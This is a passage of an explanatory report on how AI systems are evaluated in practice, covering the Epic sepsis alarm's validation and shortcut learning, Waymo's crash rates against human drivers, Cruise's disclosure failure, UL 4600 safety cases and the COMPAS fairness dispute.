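Distribution shift probably explains part of the gap. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites, and got an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest AUCs came from the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of stays. The researchers who studied that network suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

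Patients at the same hospital can also change over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic arrived. The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong, but nobody could have checked the model against a disease that did not exist when Epic collected its data.

Another part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the disagreement to the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

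An AUC for a sepsis alarm means little without the definition of sepsis used to calculate it. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on one set of patients, using three standard definitions of the condition. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

The most damaging problem concerns timing. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. Those orders go into the record, and the model reads the record. It may then raise an alert because the doctor is already worried. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan by changing which scores they counted:

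| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so alerts that are right 5% of the time provide almost no information. The first row is useless to a clinician because many of its scores were calculated after the patient already had sepsis.

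Some of the drop between the second and third rows occurs because there is less data about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, and the larger drop suggests that the model depended partly on clinicians' suspicions. But the comparison also suggests that early sepsis is hard for any model of this kind to predict.

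### Shortcut learning and underspecification

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what its users want it to detect. An order for antibiotics is one such shortcut. The best-known medical example comes from a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients had come largely from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. The networks gave weight to features such as the markers that hospitals put at the edges of their X-rays. They were very accurate on new images from the same sources and much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

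The underlying problem is underspecification, which means that several models can fit the training data and do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in use. Marcus's networks that failed on odd numbers had the same problem. With the X-rays, a model that detected the disease and one that detected the hospital would give nearly the same answers, so testing on held-back images from the same hospitals could not tell them apart.

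External validation can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Hospital markers differ from place to place, so a shortcut based on them can fail elsewhere. But doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders could appear accurate at every hospital. Exposing that shortcut took a test like Kamran's, which removed the scores that came after the orders.

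### Epic's reply

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the Michigan results, saying the researchers had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The complaint about tuning is stronger, and Epic's next version emphasized tuning much more.

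Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This is a fair point, since clinicians do not need help with the obvious cases. However, staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of the 183.

Epic said its customers' administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs, according to MedCity News (2021). That made the model fairly transparent to those customers in NIST's terms, and as a logistic regression it was also among the easiest models to explain. But hospitals could not tell from either fact how well the model would work on their own patients.

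### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that replaces the single formula with an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions and corrects errors left by earlier trees. Epic trained the model on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. A hospital can also retrain the model on its own past patients.

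In the largest independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new one. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the old one had 0.65 to 0.84. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three hospitals around Boston. All three studies used forms of the Sepsis-3 definition. The last column below shows how often alerts were right when the model caught about 60% of cases.

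| Test | Stays or visits | Tuned locally? | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This is a real improvement. The alarm also seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they stopped counting scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but stopping at the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

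The high AUCs still overstate the model's performance. In Dutta's test, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues identified a second reason. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score, and for patients with sepsis it considers only the period before onset. It therefore doesn't count false alarms earlier in those patients' stays, though staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. When Tuttle's team instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later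 true one. Tuning may help, since Wong and colleagues got per-score AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with their tuned models, though they used a somewhat different method and a 12-hour window.

It is also unclear whether the warnings come early enough. Dutta's median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis onset. But in a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. In Wong's study, however, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Clinicians are probably quicker when reading a written case than on a busy ward because they know that something is wrong with the patient.

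According to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### What vendors had to disclose

In late 2023 the US health department finalised HTI-1, a rule covering federally certified health record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. From January 2025, software that offered a predictive tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how developers had validated it, and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage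 the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

The requirement is about to end, because on 26 October 2026 the department's health technology office, ONC, finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that eliminates these "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, ONC scheduled the change to decision-support tools for that date. ONC argues that the rule as a whole reduces burdens on developers and hospitals and supports innovation.

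The disclosures would probably have prevented only part of the trouble with the first sepsis model. Epic's customers already had a performance figure, and it was misleading. A careful hospital might have learned about the billing codes from a clear account of the training data and validation, but it would still have needed to run its own test. Without the rule, a hospital can ask for the same information before it signs a contract, although small hospitals have less power to insist on it.

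### What a hospital should test

Before switching on a sepsis alarm, a hospital needs to do at least the following:

1. Decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins, then set a pass mark. Staff should do this before they see any results.
2. Run the model silently on current patients. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians.
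3. Repeat the analysis without any scores that came after staff had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis.
4. Choose the threshold locally. To catch 60% of cases, Wong's four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, so copying a neighbour's setting could swamp the staff or silence the alarm.
5. Count the alerts that each ward would get, with any muting switched on, and count the patients whom the model cannot score in time. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, which the new version needs for a reliable score that early.
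6. Break the results down by ward and type of patient. In Tuttle's test the AUC was 0.87 for the youngest patients and 0.75 for those over 69, who had the most sepsis. Neither Wong's team nor Tuttle's found a marked disadvantage for any racial group.

How accurate alerts need to be should depend on what staff do in response. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% of alerts should be right, but the second version did not reach that level at any threshold in Dutta's test, so its score alone cannot justify giving antibiotics. If an alert only prompts a nurse to spend a minute checking the patient, a hospital might reasonably accept five false alarms for every true one.

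Accuracy is harder to measure after the switch. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. The alarm can then appear accurate because staff acted on it. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant change. A hospital should keep making that comparison and recheck the model whenever its patients, laboratory tests or record-keeping change.

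It should also find out whether patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links the Epic model to better outcomes. That study, which used billing codes to identify cases, found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. But if staff become more aware of sepsis and start recording milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even when treatment hasn't improved. A hospital could avoid this problem by introducing the alarm on randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths among all patients there with deaths among all patients on the other wards.

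## Driverless taxis measured against human drivers

Marcus's example of AI failing in the open world was a self-driving car that can handle highways but not a crowded street in a snowstorm. Driverless taxis have since made it possible to check such claims by counting crashes. Waymo, the largest American operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's published safety data.

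### How to compare a taxi with a person

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, usually in millions. It is hard to compare the rates of driverless taxis and human drivers fairly, because companies and people report crashes differently.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes. Until June 2025 that included almost any contact, however slight. Figures for human drivers come from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the unreported 32%. Nobody has a good estimate of how many crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury go unreported, so Waymo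 leaves the human rates for those crashes uncorrected, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The comparison also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, yet it looks twice as dangerous if the human figure counts crashes and the Waymo figure counts vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

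Finally, the human and driverless crash rates have to come from similar roads. Waymo uses human crashes from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Driving late at night is riskier, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

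### The crash figures

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The intervals are calculated from the counts using a standard formula for rare events. They account for random variation but not for errors in the human benchmark. For instance, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

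Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently in 2025 with 56.7 million miles of data. They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the current figures, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of that kind, where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo has done least well with front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

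The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to the reporting problem, reading the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

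The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and his co-authors put the rate at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since Teoh's team used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on the benchmark. Even against the lower figure, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city.

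Part of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars. A driverless taxi has no driver to hurt, and about half of the crashed Waymos in Teoh's sample were empty. But Waymo's crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as those that injured someone, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

So the general claim that AI is too fragile for busy streets is wrong, at least for these cars in these cities. Marcus's snowstorm remains untested, because none of the five cities in the data gets much snow. The cars also stay within areas Waymo has chosen and can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Fair criticism has to take these safeguards into account, but they also limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

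### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how much. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than people, n has to be large enough that a fleet as dangerous as people would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

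n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet that killed people 20% less often than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

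Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, which assumes no deaths. But Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo to January 2025. The same method requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

The national death rate is a crude benchmark because it includes freeways and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced six fatal crashes. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence if it had one fatal crash, but would narrowly miss that threshold with two. Any fatal crashes would be among the three in Waymo's most severe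 category, but the company doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough to test them statistically.

Waymo has therefore not driven enough miles to show whether its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A lower death rate is still the best guess, because serious injuries and deaths share many causes, especially speed, and Waymo has had about a twentieth of the serious crashes expected. Kalra and Paddock also calculate as if nothing were known about the car's safety before its first mile. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected that nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in advance. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

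Waymo keeps changing its software, and its totals combine all the versions. Miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

### School buses and other unusual situations

A low crash rate can hide dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymos slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them.

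NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its vehicles going around a stopped bus. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

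The fix does not seem to have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it identified came after the date of the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

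Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so violations like these would not add to the crash rates in the table. The counts from Austin and Atlanta don't show whether Waymos pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do, because they don't include how many stopped buses Waymos met or the rate at which human drivers pass them.

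In 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. That August a man died in Dallas when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

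### What Cruise failed to disclose

A collision much like the one in Dallas ended driverless service by Waymo's main rival, Cruise, a General Motors company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it made her injuries worse.

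Cruise did not give regulators a full account of the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits that month, saying, among other reasons, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi business.

A regulator can keep a fleet on the road after a bad crash if it can learn what went wrong and judge the repair, which requires trusting the operator's account. Safety statistics also depend on what operators disclose. Teoh and his co-authors found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo published adequate mileage data. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether Cruise was safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

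### Safety cases and UL 4600

Crash statistics are available only after a car is on the road, so developers use a safety case to decide whether to deploy it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Waymo says that before it deploys a new configuration, it breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for acceptable performance, and checks the evidence against them. Crash data collected after deployment then serve as a check on that process.

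UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for safety cases, which are arguments that a product is safe. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The developer has to state each safety claim, give the reasoning for it, and supply evidence. The standard also contains long lists of hazards and design problems to consider, so that developers don't overlook inconvenient ones. An independent assessor has to review the case. After deployment, the developer has to monitor measurements that would reveal a false claim, and revise the case if they reveal one.

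For example, suppose a developer claims that its taxis are acceptably safe near schools. One supporting claim is that a taxi that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus's lights go off. The evidence might be thousands of simulated encounters, trials on a closed track, and recordings from the road. The developer must also give a reason to believe that the simulated buses resemble real ones, including buses that are partly hidden or stopped on a hill. Every illegal pass in service counts against the supporting claim, even if no child is nearby. Further violations after a fix would show that the developer had misunderstood the cause or tested the repair badly.

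A safety case partly addresses Marcus and Davis's complaint that machine learning has no procedure for guaranteeing performance within a stated tolerance. It gives no guarantee, but it requires developers to state where they expect the system to work and why. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test, so two developers could follow it and aim for different levels of safety. The quality of the result depends heavily on the assessor, who has to be willing to reject a well-written argument backed by weak evidence.

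### Whether the human driver is the right comparison

Many passengers who could not take a driverless taxi would take a car with a human driver, so refusing to trust driverless taxis also gets people hurt, although nobody can identify them. At the benchmark rates, human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had 841 more injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin's analysis of an earlier version of the data and presents the results as a possible public-health breakthrough. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they are much better.

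This argument is strong against anyone who would ban the cars because they sometimes crash, but weaker as a definition of "safe enough". Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat it without driving as well as a person can. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would want a tougher benchmark. Nobody has the mileage data to construct one properly, but Waymo's margin in serious crashes is wide. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the share were similar for serious-injury crashes, removing all the alcohol-related ones from the benchmark would still leave human drivers with about 34, compared with Waymo's three.

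Another objection is that thousands of Waymos run much the same software and may all make the same mistake, whereas a bad human driver affects only one car. A faulty update could cause many crashes before anyone stopped it, and the fleet's average safety record before the update would not reveal the danger. Shared software also lets a company repair every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, but the school-bus recall shows that a repair can reach every car and still not work. The sensible precaution is to try each update on a few cars first and to be able to halt the rest quickly.

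Critics also distrust figures that come from the company. Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash reports are compulsory and public, and Waymo publishes what researchers need to link them to its totals. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and Teoh's team had to rely on it too. But for Waymo's injury-crash rate to equal the human one, the company would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, as expected from Waymo's figures, although this method cannot show how often the cars crash. Compulsory mileage reports, which Teoh and colleagues recommend, would be a better solution.

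The hardest objection to driverless taxis is that they expose pedestrians and cyclists to a risk that, unlike passengers, they did not choose. So far, pedestrians and cyclists also seem to be safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. Waymo counts 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected with human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. Teoh's much smaller sample had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to say whether the rate was lower or higher than for human drivers. But a fleet that injures fewer people overall can still put some people at greater risk than human drivers did. A regulator could reasonably require that this not happen to any group of road users, and Waymo's crash rates cannot show whether the company meets that condition for children getting off school buses.

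## COMPAS and why a risk score cannot satisfy every definition of fairness

A system can do well on average and still put one group at greater risk. That possibility is central to a long dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells the score, and officials use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since its launch in 1998.

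According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the main version of COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions. They cover topics such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but not race. The software produces one score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending in general and another for the risk of violent reoffending. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

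### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

The dispute began in May 2016, when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people jailed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters searched public records for new arrests within two years of each score and counted these as reoffending. They classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

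| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

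Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, as the last row of the table shows. Other researchers added that Black and white defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, reoffended at similar rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that both claims were approximately true in ProPublica's data.

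ProPublica mistakenly left out people it could not follow for two years, unless they had already reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the last row of the table, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The finding also held when ProPublica counted only high scores instead of grouping medium scores with them. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

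### Three definitions of a fair score

Both sides had their facts right but were using different fairness criteria. Most of the criteria that researchers have proposed belong to one of three families:

- Equal selection rates: the system flags the same share of each group. COMPAS fails this test by a wide margin, 59% to 35%. The criterion may suit hiring or university admissions, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Even a perfect predictor would fail it if one group reoffended more often.
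- Equal error rates: the false positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false negative rate. ProPublica used this criterion.
- Equal calibration or predictive value: a score or a flag means the same chance of reoffending in each group. Northpointe and its defenders used this one.

Calibration and predictive value are closely related, but a calibrated score can still have different predictive values for different groups. Calibration compares people with the same score, while predictive value compares everyone above the threshold. If the flagged people in one group mostly score 9 and those in the other mostly score 5, a flag will be right more often in the first group, even if every score is calibrated.

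### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from the property Northpointe was defending. The proof needs only four quantities, all measured within one group. The base rate is p. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. For a group of N people:

1. The number who reoffend is pN. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR).
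2. A share PPV of all flags are right and the rest are wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 600 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both:

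| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Right flags | 195 | 156 |
| Wrong flags | 130 | 104 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct. The second group has a lower false positive rate because it has fewer wrong flags and more people who did not reoffend.

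A designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. One option is to keep predictive value equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, but Chouldechova calculates that the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Another is to equalise the false positive and false negative rates and let predictive value vary. If both groups in Broward County had the rates that ProPublica found for all defendants together (32% false positives and 37% false negatives), a higher-risk label would be right for 67% of Black defendants and 56% of white ones, which would give officials good reason to take the label more seriously when the defendant was Black.

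### The impossibility theorem

A score without any threshold has the same conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the score is a probability calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. They proved that no method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

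The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, with the same x and y in both groups. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a score that is never wrong, for which y is 1, x is 0 and the right-hand side is undefined.

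The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software. It also has an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either be nearly perfect or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates. In practice there may be some room for compromise. Bell and colleagues showed in 2023 that the conflict is milder if practitioners accept deviations of 2% to 10%, as davidhoze notes in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*.

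### Error rates or calibration

The case for equal error rates starts with defendants who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg and his co-authors observe that if these defendants get higher scores in one group than in the other, they have done nothing to warrant it. Chouldechova calculates that if a higher-risk label added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve an average of about six more days than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. Longer criminal records among Black defendants explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

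A court that accepts this argument will usually need a different threshold for each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example using the Broward data on violent crime. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, it should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. The best way by this standard to equalise false positive rates is to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense in this order.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this harms both groups, because the court jails some white defendants needlessly and releases riskier Black defendants, and the victims of violent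 crime mostly come from the offender's own community.

They also object that a false positive rate depends heavily on who else is in the group. Suppose the authorities begin prosecuting many Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them before trial because they are unlikely to be violent. The number of people wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who don't reoffend goes up, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. The statistic has improved because the authorities are treating Black people more harshly. A developer could also equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants, though in the Broward data this works only once the predictions for them are barely better than chance.

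Corbett-Davies and Goel would apply one threshold to everyone, using the most accurate estimates of risk available. They do not think calibration is enough. A lender could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and turn down creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would still be perfectly calibrated by race. So a court that adopts this view still has to check whether the score leaves out information that would help predict risk. COMPAS, as Broward County used it, failed that check for sex, because women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

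Most philosophers who have joined the debate favor calibration. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, so it cannot be unfair to anyone because of their room.

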